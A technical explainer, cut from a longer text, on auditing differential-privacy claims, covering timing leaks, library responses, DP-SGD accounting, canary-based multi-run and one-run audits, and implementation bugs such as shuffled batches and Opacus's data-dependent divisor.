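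A timing leak violates the claim only if the claim covers running time as an output. This matters for an online database, where anyone who sends a query can time the response, more than for a published table, which nobody outside the statistics office can time as it is generated. An implementation can prevent the leak by making every noise draw take the same time or by generating the noise in advance. In the private-sum test, padding every draw to 41 microseconds increased the total time by 10.5%.

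### Which libraries have been repaired

The maintainers' documented responses to these reports date mostly from 2021 and 2022.

| Library | Faults reported | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Google's library | Rounding in sums; timing of Laplace noise | Acknowledged both; said it was working on the sums |
| Diffprivlib | Overflow and rounding in sums; digits of the noise | Acknowledged; offers snapping as an option |
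| OpenDP and SmartNoise | Rounding in sums; digits of the noise | Acknowledged; OpenDP began changing its sums |
| Opacus | Digits of Gaussian noise | Proposed a mitigation |
| Chorus | Rounding in sums; digits of the noise | Said it was working on the sums |
| Tumult | None in these studies | Uses interval refining for Laplace noise |

Most of these responses are acknowledgements or promises, so a version installed today may still be vulnerable. Optional protections help only if software built on these libraries uses them. OpenDP and SmartNoise Core warned users before enabling floating-point noise, but Haney and colleagues found that SmartNoise SQL, which relies on them, enabled it by default without a warning. Casacuberta and colleagues published their attack code, so users can run the same pairs of datasets against their installed version.

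## Auditing private model training by repeated runs

An auditor can run a noisy count a million times in seconds, but training a neural network privately can take hours, and a single training run adds noise thousands of times. Audits of private training therefore have far fewer runs, and their results depend heavily on what the auditor is allowed to insert into the training process and how much of that process they can see.

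### How DP-SGD works and where its epsilon comes from

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training measures the network's error on an example (the loss) and computes the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each parameter. Moving the parameters a little in the opposite direction reduces the loss. DP-SGD adds clipping and noise to this procedure. One step works as follows:

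1. Draw a random batch. Each of the N training examples enters it independently with probability q (Poisson sampling).
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient: if its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
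5. Divide the noisy sum by a batch size, multiply it by a learning rate, and subtract the result from the parameters.

Clipping gives the sum a sensitivity of C when one example is added or removed. If an example were certain to be in the batch, one step would satisfy μ-GDP with μ = 1/σ, and T steps would satisfy it with μ = √T/σ. Step 5 is post-processing, provided the batch size and learning rate do not depend on the data.

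Random sampling makes the guarantee much stronger, because an observer doesn't know which steps used a given example. Suppose a developer trains on 60,000 images for 60 passes through the data, with batches averaging 256 images and a noise multiplier of 1.1. That takes about 14,000 steps. If every image took part in every step, μ would be about 108 and epsilon over 6,000. With sampling, a given image takes part in about one step in 234, and epsilon is between 2 and 3 at a delta of 0.00001.

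A program called a privacy accountant does this calculation, and better accountants give much smaller proven epsilons for the same algorithm. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) reports that simple composition gives epsilons far above 10,000 for accurate networks, while an accountant published in 2016 brought them below 10.

The accountant assumes an observer who sees the model after every step because, as Nasr and colleagues explain, nobody knew how to analyse the final model of a deep network directly. For convex models, a simpler class in which every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, a direct analysis exists and gives a substantially stronger guarantee.

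### What the auditor inserts and sees

The canary can be an ordinary example, such as a random photograph, or a crafted one, perhaps with a wrong label or with pixels chosen to have a large effect on the model. A stronger auditor skips the example and inserts a crafted gradient in step 4. The proof permits this because it covers any vector of length C or less, whether or not it was computed from an image. A real attacker could do the same in federated learning, where participants compute gradients on their own devices and a malicious participant can send the server anything. The most powerful auditor also crafts the rest of the dataset.

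The auditor may see anything from the final model's predictions to the parameters after every step. An auditor who sees only the predictions usually uses the loss on the canary as the distinguisher, because a model tends to have a lower loss on an example it trained on. An auditor who sees the parameters can look for the canary's gradient directly.

### Poisoned examples

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) used canaries based on data poisoning, where an attacker inserts training examples to change a model's behaviour. A standard poisoning attack stamps a small pattern on an image and gives it a wrong label. It relies on large gradients, which DP-SGD clips. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the standard attack never proved a lower bound on epsilon above 0.11, even when training used clipping but no noise and therefore had no finite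 epsilon.

The alternative, ClipBKD, uses a canary whose gradient is easy to recognise rather than large. In logistic regression, an example's gradient points in the same direction as the example. ClipBKD therefore places the canary in the direction in which the training data vary least. The canary has a length similar to that of the other examples and the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Ordinary examples hardly change the model in that direction, so the canary's small effect is still detectable after clipping.

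After choosing the threshold on separate models, the auditors trained 500 models with the canary and 500 without it for each setting. They tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 copies of the canary. Group privacy requires dividing the bound from k copies by k. They reported the best of the four bounds at 99% confidence, although allowing for the choice among four would reduce the confidence to 96%.

For a small network trained on shopping records with a claimed epsilon of 4, ClipBKD gave a lower bound of 0.46, compared with 0.04 for ordinary membership inference. Most of ClipBKD's bounds were within a factor of about 12 of the claimed epsilon. Jagielski and colleagues therefore concluded that further analysis could not match the earlier improvements in privacy accounting, which had reduced the proven epsilon more than a thousandfold.

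Their experiments also show how misleading a low bound can be. The table gives results for Fashion-MNIST with a clipping limit of 1. Training normally starts from random parameters, and the auditors varied their spread.

| Spread of the starting parameters | Bound at a claimed epsilon of 4 | Bound without any noise |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed start) | 0.75 | 4.54 |
| Half the usual spread | 0.52 | 0.95 |
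| Usual spread | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Twice the usual spread | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The highest value the audit can return with 500 runs per dataset is 4.54, so the attack that produced it made no mistakes. When the starting parameters were widely spread, the same audit returned 0.09 for training without noise. The random start hid the canary from this attack, but it doesn't lower the epsilon in the privacy proof, which treats the starting parameters as known.

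### Six auditors of increasing strength

To learn which of the observer's assumed powers matter, Nasr and colleagues audited DP-SGD with six combinations of canary and access. Most combinations had 1,000 trials, which limits the bound to 5.6. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and Purchase (shopping records). The claimed epsilon and the dataset differ between rows of the table, so the bounds are best compared as fractions of the claimed epsilon.

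| Auditor inserts | Auditor sees | Lower bound on epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| A random ordinary example | Loss of the final model | 0.31 for a claim of 4 (CIFAR-10) |
| A crafted example | Loss of the final model | Roughly a tenth of the claim |
| A crafted example | Every intermediate model | 0.25 for a claim of 2 (Purchase) |
| A new crafted example at each step | Every intermediate model | 0.37 for a claim of 2 (Purchase) |
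| A crafted gradient | Every intermediate model | 0.3 for a claim of 1 |
| A crafted gradient in a crafted dataset | Every intermediate model | 3.6 for a claim of 4 |

On MNIST, the first auditor did no better than guessing, probably because handwritten digits are so alike that adding one more hardly changes the model. To craft the examples, the auditor trained "shadow" models in the same way as the target and used them to find an image with a high loss. Lu and colleagues later tried this kind of canary on DP-SGD and found it performed about as well as ClipBKD.

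Access to every intermediate model helped the attack surprisingly little when the canary was a fixed example. Nasr and colleagues inferred that the final model leaks almost as much as the whole sequence, but their attack used only the canary's average or maximum loss over the training steps. Later audits that used the model parameters gained far more from the intermediate models.

To keep anything from obscuring the canary, the last auditor labelled random inputs with the untrained network's own predictions, which made their gradients close to zero, and set the learning rate to zero so that the model never changed. Each step then published noise, plus the canary's gradient if the canary was in the batch. The DP-SGD guarantee still applies to this setup, although no developer would train a model this way, because it holds for any dataset and any learning rate. The result was 3.6 for a claimed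 epsilon of 4, so no accountant can reduce epsilon much further unless it assumes a weaker observer.

### Near-tight audits from two training runs

*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr et al., 2023) showed how to audit without a contrived dataset or thousands of runs. The auditor trains one model with a crafted gradient, called a canary, and one without it. After each training step, they measure how far the noisy gradient sum points in the canary's direction. The audit works on natural data because a network has so many parameters that the gradients of ordinary examples barely overlap with a well-chosen canary.

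Each step supplies one observation, so 1,000 steps give 1,000 scores with the canary and 1,000 without. If the noise multiplier is 1 and the canary takes part in every step, these scores follow the same two distributions as the earlier count with Gaussian noise. The auditor would therefore again find that μ is at least 0.83, which means the code's effective noise multiplier is at most 1.2. An accountant then converts this single-step result into an epsilon for the whole run.

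The saving depends on assuming that all steps in the code are alike and that the accountant combines them correctly. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that the canary took part in every step of these white-box audits. The audits therefore tested clipping and noise but not how the program draws its batches.

When the claimed epsilon is 4 or more, even the bounds that Dorseuil and colleagues corrected for the choice of threshold are much closer to the claim than most of the 2021 bounds. The corrected bounds also come from ordinary training data.

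### When only the final model is visible

Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, returned to the auditor who sees only the final model. Their main idea was to craft the starting parameters. The privacy proof holds for any starting point, so an auditor may choose one that makes the canary stand out, where Jagielski and colleagues had only varied how random the start was. At a claimed epsilon of 10, they obtained these estimates:

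| Dataset | 1,000 records | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.21 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.95 | 4.96 |

In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2025), Cebere, Bellet and Papernot let the auditor insert crafted gradients but hid the intermediate models. When the auditor inserted one at every step, hiding those models gave no extra privacy.

To see why, suppose the other examples contribute nothing in the canary's direction. After T steps, the canary has moved the final model by T units in that direction, and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of σ√T. The ratio of the canary's shift to the noise is √T/σ, which equals the μ that the accountant computes for an observer who sees every step.

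The result changes when the canary enters only a random fraction q of the steps, because it moves the final model by about qT units and μ is then about q√T/σ. An observer who sees every step can raise μ to about q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)) by giving most weight to the steps where the canary seems to be present. For the 60,000 images above, the two values are 0.46 and 0.57. With a noise multiplier of 0.5 instead of 1.1, they would be 1.0 and 3.7, so hiding the intermediate models would reduce μ much more.

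The calculation assumes that the other gradients stay the same when the canary changes the model's parameters. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues propose a heuristic based on the similar assumption that the model has a linear structure. It predicted the results of their audits, so a developer can use it before training to roughly estimate what the final model will leak. They also built artificial counterexamples that leak more than the heuristic predicts. In a real network, an early change to the parameters affects all later gradients, which could in principle preserve information that the sum above would lose.

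Cebere, Bellet and Papernot matched the theoretical bound for occasional insertions only with large batches and a loss function designed for the purpose. For ordinary networks with random sampling, it is unclear how much of the gap between the bound and the audit's estimate comes from weak attacks and how much from the protection of hiding the intermediate models. A developer who relies on the smaller audited estimate is therefore assuming that the attacks are close to the best possible.

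### A bug caught by training 200,000 models

All these audits studied DP-SGD itself. *Debugging Differential Privacy* used the same methods to test a specific program, Backpropagation Clipping, which clips the signals that pass through each layer of a network instead of clipping the finished gradient. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with an epsilon of 0.21 at a delta of 0.00001, about a 30-fold improvement on the state of the art.

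The auditors treated the code as a black box and looked only at the final model's loss on the canary. To choose a canary, they took the first 25 images from the MNIST test set, gave them wrong labels and stamped a checkerboard in the corner of each. They trained 1,000 models with each image, plus 1,000 without any, and kept the image that gave the largest bound. They used another 2,000 models to choose a loss threshold of 2.64. They then discarded all these models to avoid selection bias.

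The main experiment trained 100,000 models on the 60,000 MNIST images and 100,000 on the same images plus the canary. The loss on the canary was below the threshold for 174 models that had not seen it and 4,922 that had. Allowing for sampling error, the false positive rate was at most 0.274% and the true positive rate at least 4.491%. The lower bound on epsilon was therefore 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value, with a probability of error below one in ten billion.

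The auditors then found the cause in the code. The program clipped each example's signal after the loss function had divided it by the batch size. One example could therefore change the summed gradient by the full clipping limit, but the code divided the sensitivity by the batch size again. With batches of 4,096, the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers confirmed the bug and began increasing the noise, which greatly reduces the model's accuracy.

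A bug of that size should have removed almost all protection. Reducing the noise by a factor of 4,096 multiplies μ by 4,096, from below 0.1 to the hundreds. The audit measured only 2.79 because it used a single mislabelled image and only the final loss. This result refuted the claim, but it gives little indication of how badly the program could leak with a better canary.

The audit also used far more models than necessary. A thousand would have been enough, and training them takes about eight hours on one graphics processor. A check inside the code would have taken even less computation. If one example can change a sum by at most s, a sum over a batch of B examples can't be longer than B × s, but the faulty program produced sums that were. *Debugging Differential Privacy* mentions two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes, so the check is worth adding to any private training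 code.

### Shuffled batches accounted for as random samples

The accountant's calculation assumes Poisson sampling, which produces batches of varying size. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size, because this is faster and easier to program. Developers often shuffle but report the epsilon for Poisson sampling.

During one pass through the data, Poisson sampling omits a given example about 37% of the time, whereas shuffling uses it exactly once. Equal-sized batches can also reveal the canary's position.

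Suppose a program splits its data into 10,000 equal batches and makes one pass. Each gradient is a single number, the clipping limit is 1 and the noise multiplier is 0.4. Every ordinary example has a gradient of −1, and the canary has a gradient of +1. Under the zero-out relation, a blank record with a gradient of 0 replaces the canary in the neighbouring dataset. One batch's gradient sum is then 2 higher than the others if the canary is present, and 1 higher if it is absent.

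The auditor guesses "present" if any noisy sum is at least 2.5 units above the ordinary level. This happens with probability 0.106 when the canary is present and 0.00009 when it is absent, so epsilon must be at least about 7. An accountant that assumed Poisson sampling would report an epsilon of about 4 at a delta of 0.00001. Ordinary batches almost never reach the threshold by chance, so the auditor is effectively testing one batch and the random order offers little protection.

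*To Shuffle or Not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2024) measured this mismatch by auditing DP-SGD with shuffled batches. For some settings from published work, the empirical epsilon was up to four times the reported one. It also found that variations of the shuffling procedure in existing code leaked more. The reported epsilon is wrong because the privacy proof assumes Poisson sampling while the program shuffles. A developer can fix this by using Poisson sampling, which Opacus supports, or an accountant that covers shuffling.

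### Dividing by the size of the dataset

The Opacus library has a different mismatch in step 5. The accountant analyses the noisy sum, but the program then divides that sum by the expected batch size, N × q. Under add/remove, the neighbouring dataset has N + 1 records, so the divisor is different. The division therefore depends on the data and is not post-processing.

The effect is easiest to see when every example has a gradient of zero. The noisy sum is then only noise, and the datasets are indistinguishable in the accountant's analysis. After the division, the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of σC/(Nq) for one dataset and σC/((N + 1)q) for the other, a relative difference of about 1/N.

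An observer can measure that difference because every parameter provides another sample of the noise. With d parameters, the observer can estimate the standard deviation to within a proportion of about 1/√(2d). Dividing the difference by this error gives

μ ≈ √(2d)/N

for one step, and √T times as much for an observer who sees T steps. The noise multiplier cancels out, so adding more noise doesn't reduce the leak.

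Wang and colleagues analysed this problem and audited the training steps of four published methods: DPSUR, DPSGD-HF, DP-FETA and PrivImage. The last three use Opacus. The auditors compared single steps on datasets of four and five images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, with 10,000 trials per result. Their distinguisher rescales the published update as each dataset would require, then checks which result looks like standard normal noise. All four methods leaked more than the usual analysis permits.

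These audits cover a narrow range of settings. The networks had from about 20,000 to more than a million parameters, so with four or five images the change in noise scale was obvious. The noise multiplier of 10 also made the claimed guarantee unusually strong. For the three Opacus-based methods, Wang and colleagues mainly tested reimplementations in an older version of the library, because that version matched the papers' formulas better than the published code did. They also tested DP-FETA's own version of Opacus on datasets of three and four images and again found a violation.

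An earlier report on the Opacus issue tracker had described the fault as a problem of small datasets. According to Wang and colleagues, Opacus gave an epsilon of about 1.2 where an audit measured about 2.5, but the accounting was tight for large datasets. Cebere and colleagues, whose grey-box audit flagged the division, also call it a violation for small datasets because the leak shrinks as the dataset grows. They add that the issue had gone unpatched for more than two years.

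According to the formula, that description holds for a fixed network, where the leak shrinks as N grows, but a larger network can cancel this reduction. The leak also depends on rounding. According to Wang and colleagues' table of versions, Opacus has rounded the expected batch size down to a whole number since version 1.0. With q = 0.005, adding one record leaves the rounded number unchanged for 199 dataset sizes out of 200, and the leak disappears. At the remaining size, the divisor changes by a whole unit, for example from 700 to 701, a far larger proportional change than 1/N.

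The table applies the formula to a billion-parameter network and to the two network sizes that Wang and colleagues used for their large-dataset calculations. The usual accounting for 200 steps, with q = 0.005 and a noise multiplier of 10, gives a μ of only about 0.007.

| Divisor | Records | Parameters | μ for one step | μ for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 60,000 | 26,010 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
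| Exact | 60,000 | 1,485,217 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Exact | 60,000 | 1 billion | 0.75 | 10.5 |
| Rounded, 700 to 701 | 140,199 | 26,010 | 0.33 | 4.6 |
| Rounded, 700 to 701 | 140,199 | 1,485,217 | 2.5 | 35 |

The first row exceeds the claim but would hardly help an attacker. The second corresponds to an epsilon of about 1.6 at a delta of 0.00001, and the last two rows offer little or no protection at that dataset size. Nobody has audited these cases. Wang and colleagues say their test needs too much computation for large datasets, and their own large-dataset results are theoretical. Those results also assume an observer who knows which records entered each batch, so by themselves they show only a potential violation when q is below 1. The example with zero gradients shows an actual violation without that assumption, because its output is the same mixture of noise whichever records the program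 draws.

The noise scale leaks the number of records, not their contents. To use it against a person, an attacker would have to know the exact size of the rest of the dataset. Many developers publish the size of their training set anyway, and doing so already rules out any finite epsilon under add/remove adjacency. The fault may therefore matter less in practice than it appears from the table, but the stated claim is still false.

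The zero-out relation fits the program better than replace-one. Both keep N fixed, which makes the division harmless. Under zero-out, swapping a real record for a blank one moves the sum of clipped gradients by at most C, so the epsilon that the accountant reports for add/remove still holds. Under replace-one, the sum can move by 2C, so the noise is only half as large relative to the sensitivity and that epsilon would be too low.

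A developer who wants to keep the add/remove claim has to divide the noisy sum by a number that does not come from the data. Cebere and colleagues recommend that libraries ask users to state the dataset size or, if it is private, use part of the privacy budget on a noisy estimate. The same applies to the sampling probability, which Opacus also derives from the dataset. Opacus also has a setting that leaves the noisy sum undivided, which makes the update match the mechanism that the accountant analyses.

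## Auditing from a single training run

Most of the audits in the previous section trained hundreds or thousands of models and got one observation from each. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), get many observations from one model by inserting many canaries at once. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Choose m canaries and flip a fair coin for each. Heads puts the canary in the training data, and tails leaves it out.
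2. Train one model on the included canaries and any ordinary data.
3. Give every canary a score. A black-box auditor uses the final model's loss on the canary, with a low loss counting as a high score. A white-box auditor adds up how far each training update points along the canary's gradient.
4. Guess "present" for the highest scores and "absent" for the lowest, and abstain on the rest.
5. Compare the r guesses with the coin flips and count the correct ones.

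Abstaining helps because a guess about a canary with a middling score is little better than a coin flip.

### Why correlated guesses still give a valid bound

All the canaries affect the same model, so the guesses are correlated, but the usual confidence intervals require independent trials. Earlier auditors who attacked many records in one run assumed independence. Group privacy would account for the correlation, but it would multiply epsilon by the number of canaries.

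Steinke and colleagues avoid both problems. They prove that if training satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, then for every number v,

Pr[at least v correct guesses] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, p) ≥ v], where p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

The proof begins with a single canary. Before training, the odds that it is present are 1 to 1. The guesses are computed from the model alone, so by post-processing, any particular list of guesses is at most e^ε times as likely with the canary as without it. By Bayes' theorem, the odds given the list are at most e^ε to 1. The guess about this canary is therefore correct with probability at most p.

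Suppose the auditor checks the guesses one at a time. Differential privacy holds whatever else is in the dataset, and the coin flips are independent, so each guess has a probability of at most p of being correct, even when the auditor knows the earlier flips and therefore which earlier guesses were correct. The number of correct guesses is therefore no more likely to reach any given value than the number of heads in r independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

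For δ = 0 this result cannot be improved, because an ε-differentially private program can produce exactly this binomial count. One such program reports each coin flip truthfully with probability p, as in the 1965 survey technique.

### A worked example

An auditor decides in advance to make 100 guesses, and 95 are correct. The lower bound is the largest epsilon at which the probability of at least 95 correct guesses is no more than 5%. Under a binomial distribution, that probability is 5% when each guess has a 0.898 chance of being correct, so the bound is ln(0.898/0.102), or about 2.2. Using the observed accuracy of 95% without allowing for luck would give 2.9.

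| Guesses | Correct | Lower bound on epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 7.4 |

With r guesses, the highest possible bound is about ln(r/3), so the number of guesses now limits the audit as the number of runs did before. The auditor must also choose the number of guesses before seeing the scores. In their experiments, Steinke and colleagues instead tried several numbers and reported the best result. They acknowledge that this should lower the stated confidence, and that auditors commonly ignore the problem.

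### What delta costs

When delta is positive, the theorem has an extra term. The probability of at least v correct guesses can exceed the binomial probability by up to

δ × m × α, where α is the largest value of (2/i) × Pr[v − i ≤ Binomial(r, p) < v] for any i from 1 to m.

This term allows for rare outputs that reveal several coin flips. It grows with m, the number of canaries the auditor randomised, even if the auditor abstains on most of them. With the same 95 correct guesses out of 100 and a delta of 0.00001, the bound is still 2.2 if there were only 100 canaries. It is 2.1 if the auditor picked the 100 guesses from 10,000 canaries, and about 0.6 if the auditor picked them from 100,000.

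Steinke and colleagues show the effect in an idealised experiment with 100,000 canaries, where the program publishes each coin flip with Gaussian noise. Each canary has a true epsilon of 4.38 at a delta of 0.00001, the same as the earlier count with Gaussian noise. The best one-run bound is 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510.

Most of this gap arises, as before, because the full epsilon appears only in extremely rare outputs with Gaussian noise, and turning a score into a yes-or-no guess discards how extreme it was. Getting 1,439 of 1,510 guesses right corresponds to an epsilon of only 3.0, even before allowing for sampling error and delta.

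The rest arises because the theorem must hold for every algorithm that satisfies the claim. Steinke and colleagues describe a "pathological" one that usually behaves like the survey technique, but in 5% of runs also reveals some extra coin flips. With 1,500 guesses about 100,000 canaries, it can reveal 1.3% of the guessed flips in those runs, more than 1,000 times delta. DP-SGD is unlikely to behave this way, but the theorem must cover algorithms that do. They conclude that the theorem can't be improved much without assuming more about the algorithm.

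### Interference between canaries

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) studies the best result that one-run audits can achieve and identifies interference as the main barrier. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) explains that including or excluding one canary can change another canary's score, which makes the second canary's presence harder to infer.

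In an extreme case, a program publishes an exact count of the included canaries. It has no finite epsilon, and a multi-run audit with a single canary would detect this almost immediately. But with 100 canaries, a one-run auditor can use the count only to see whether more or fewer than half are present. Guessing the majority answer for every canary would be right about 54 times out of 100 on average, which usually gives a lower bound of zero. The faulty hospital count would pass a one-run audit for the same reason.

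The audit can also miss a leak that is concentrated in very few records. Suppose a program publishes one randomly chosen person's record without noise. The auditor can then be certain of one guess, but one correct guess is not enough to show a violation, because a random guess would be right half the time.

One-run audits work better on large models, where each canary can have its own direction. Steinke and colleagues inserted crafted gradients that were nonzero at only one parameter, with a different parameter for each canary. In a white-box audit of training on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries, the lower bounds on epsilon were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for theoretical values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Adding ordinary training data did not weaken the audit, but the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76% at an epsilon of 8.

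Black-box auditors can insert only images, which makes the number of canaries harder to choose. Too few leave a wide confidence interval, while too many exceed what the model can memorise. Extra training data also made the black-box bounds much looser. It isn't clear whether this is because the final model reveals less or because the attacks are weak.

### Improving the white-box bound

**Trade-off curves.** *Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025) tests a whole trade-off curve instead of a single (ε, δ) claim. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the auditor pairs the canaries, includes one from each pair at random, and guesses which one was included. Swapping the two canaries in a pair turns a correct guess into a wrong one, so the claimed curve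 limits how much more likely k correct guesses can be than k − 1. The auditor applies this limit repeatedly, from the observed count down to zero, to check whether the result is too unlikely under the claim. The method remains valid when the guesses are correlated.

**Coin flips as messages.** *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) treats the training process as a noisy channel and each coin flip as a bit sent through it. A privacy claim limits how much information gets through. Steinke and colleagues prove one such limit, about 0.18 bits per canary for an epsilon of 1 and δ = 0. However, *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tight results in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* hold only for independent guesses.

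In this second paper, Xiang and colleagues aim to remove that restriction. They also make better use of abstentions by modeling how the auditor selects which guesses to release. If an auditor releases only the most confident of a huge number of guesses, that guess should be almost certain to be right, so it is weaker evidence of a violation than a correct guess about a randomly chosen canary. Their central theorem is that, for a given trade-off curve, no mechanism can produce fewer errors than one that sends every coin flip through a separate, independent channel. They report bounds that approach the true epsilon for Gaussian noise.

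The theorem can't be true for every mechanism. Consider a program that publishes nothing in 90% of runs. In the other 10%, it publishes every canary's coin flip, with each flip wrong 12% of the time. This program satisfies μ-GDP with μ = 1. At that μ, independent guesses would be right at most 69% of the time on average, so 88% accuracy on 1,000 canaries would be practically impossible, and the audit would reject the claim. But this accuracy occurs in one run out of ten, so the audit would wrongly report a violation at least twice as often as its 5% limit allows. The method may still be sound for DP-SGD with crafted gradients, because the noise on each parameter is independent, but this independence is an extra assumption about the code under test.

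**Gaussian scores.** Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, state this kind of assumption openly and skip the guesses altogether. A canary's white-box score is a sum over thousands of training steps. Each step adds Gaussian noise, plus the canary's gradient if the canary is in that step's batch. The sum is therefore close to normally distributed. With sampling probability q, T steps, a clipping limit of 1 and noise of standard deviation σ, the score divided by √T has these distributions:

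| Canary | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | σ² |
| Present | q√T | σ² + q(1 − q) |

In one of their settings, q is 0.0819, T is 2,500 and σ is 2.62, so the mean rises from 0 to 4.1 when the canary is present. The difference between these two distributions corresponds to an epsilon of about 7.5 at a delta of 0.00001. Adding up the steps therefore captures nearly all of the full privacy loss.

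The auditor estimates the two means and two standard deviations from the canaries' scores, then takes the smallest epsilon consistent with a 95% confidence region for those four numbers. At a theoretical epsilon of 8, this lower bound was 6.65, compared with 4.70 for the trade-off-curve method and 3.33 for the original method. Even with 100 canaries, the bound was tighter than those from the two earlier methods with nearly 2,500.

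Agrawal and colleagues then planted three bugs in a program with a claimed epsilon of 8. The last three columns give each method's lower bound.

| Bug | True epsilon | Original method | Trade-off curve | Gaussian scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping limit | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many training steps as planned | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
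| Twice the sampling rate in the accounting | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

The Gaussian method detected all three bugs, the trade-off-curve method two, and the original method none. The original method could not have refuted this claim however bad the bug was, because with 5,000 canaries, even guessing every one correctly would prove an epsilon of only 7.4.

These bugs change the size of the signal or the noise but leave the scores roughly Gaussian. A bug that changes the shape of the score distribution could make the Gaussian bound too high or too low. Agrawal and colleagues compared the scores of absent canaries from real training with the predicted Gaussian and found a close match except in the extreme tails, where they had few observations. An auditor who relies on this method to report a violation should make the same comparison on the program under test.

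### Designing canaries for black-box audits

A black-box auditor can't give each canary its own parameter, so researchers have tried to design images that a model will memorise. Boglioni and colleagues start with 1,000 images, train a small network on a random half of them, and measure the difference in loss between the included and excluded images. They calculate how changing each pixel would have altered that difference after the whole training run, adjust the pixels to increase it, and repeat. Although they optimise the images for ordinary training, the images also work as canaries on larger networks trained with DP-SGD.

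At a theoretical epsilon of 8, these canaries gave an average bound of 0.73 on CIFAR-10 with the trade-off-curve method, compared with 0.41 for random images and 0.23 for mislabelled ones. The bounds were higher for networks pretrained on public images and only fine-tuned with DP-SGD. The highest was 1.48, on Fashion-MNIST. At an epsilon of 1, all the canaries gave bounds close to zero.

In the same experiments, ClipBKD canaries were ineffective, although they had worked well in multi-run audits. ClipBKD puts its canary in one specific direction, and many canaries in that direction would interfere with one another.

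IBIS, a method from Dagréou and colleagues, addresses interference between canaries. It first selects as canaries training images that strongly affect their own scores but have little effect on one another's. It then adjusts their pixels to make them easier to detect, while keeping the network's internal representations of them as close to perpendicular as possible. On a CIFAR-10 model trained without privacy, IBIS detected 31% of the included canaries at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 15% for the canaries from Boglioni and colleagues. Crafting the canaries took 1.2 hours instead of 96 to 120.

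With DP-SGD, the advantage of IBIS disappears. At an epsilon of 10, the average bounds were 0.98 for IBIS and 0.86 for the earlier method, with standard deviations of 0.38 and 0.30. At an epsilon of 1, they were 0.13 and 0.12. Better canaries have therefore not closed the gap between the measured bounds and the claimed epsilon for private models, but IBIS takes much less compute than a multi-run audit. On the model without privacy, a multi-run audit detected its canary 72% of the time at the same false positive rate, but took 170 hours of GPU time, compared with 1.3 for IBIS.

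For language models, the canaries are pieces of text. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) generate unusual but readable canaries by raising a language model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. They recommend inserting the canaries in the training run that produces the deployed model, so that the audit covers that model and needs no extra run. Their main results are for a 12-billion-parameter model tuned on emails without differential privacy, so there is no claimed epsilon to compare them with. Panda and colleagues (2025) audited language models tuned with differential privacy and reported a black-box bound of about 1 at a theoretical epsilon of 4.

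### Which violations these audits can detect

The table lists the highest one-run bounds reported in these studies against a known theoretical epsilon.

| Access | Model | Theoretical epsilon | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, assuming Gaussian scores | Images, trained from scratch | 8 | 6.65 |
| White-box, without that assumption | Images, trained from scratch | 8 | 4.70 |
| Black-box | Images, trained from scratch | 10 | 0.98 |
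| Black-box | Images, privately tuned | 8 | 1.48 |
| Black-box | Text, privately tuned | 4 | About 1 |

The Gaussian method is the only one of these that can detect a moderate violation of a typical claim. In the experiments above, its bounds were 72% to 86% of the true epsilon, so a program with a claimed epsilon of 8 would probably fail the audit once its true epsilon reached 10 or 11. The trade-off-curve method can detect a violation only when the true epsilon is roughly double the claim, but its result is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution.

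Black-box audits usually measure leakage far below the claimed epsilon. If a program claimed an epsilon of 1 but its true epsilon was 10, an audit with IBIS canaries would miss the violation about half the time. Black-box audits can still catch a program that has no privacy protection. Dagréou and colleagues audited a CIFAR-10 model trained without clipping, noise or data augmentation, and detected every mislabelled image included in training at a 5% false positive rate. With 1,000 canaries, that detection rate is enough to prove an epsilon of at least about 2.6, which would refute a claim of 1 but not a claim of 8.

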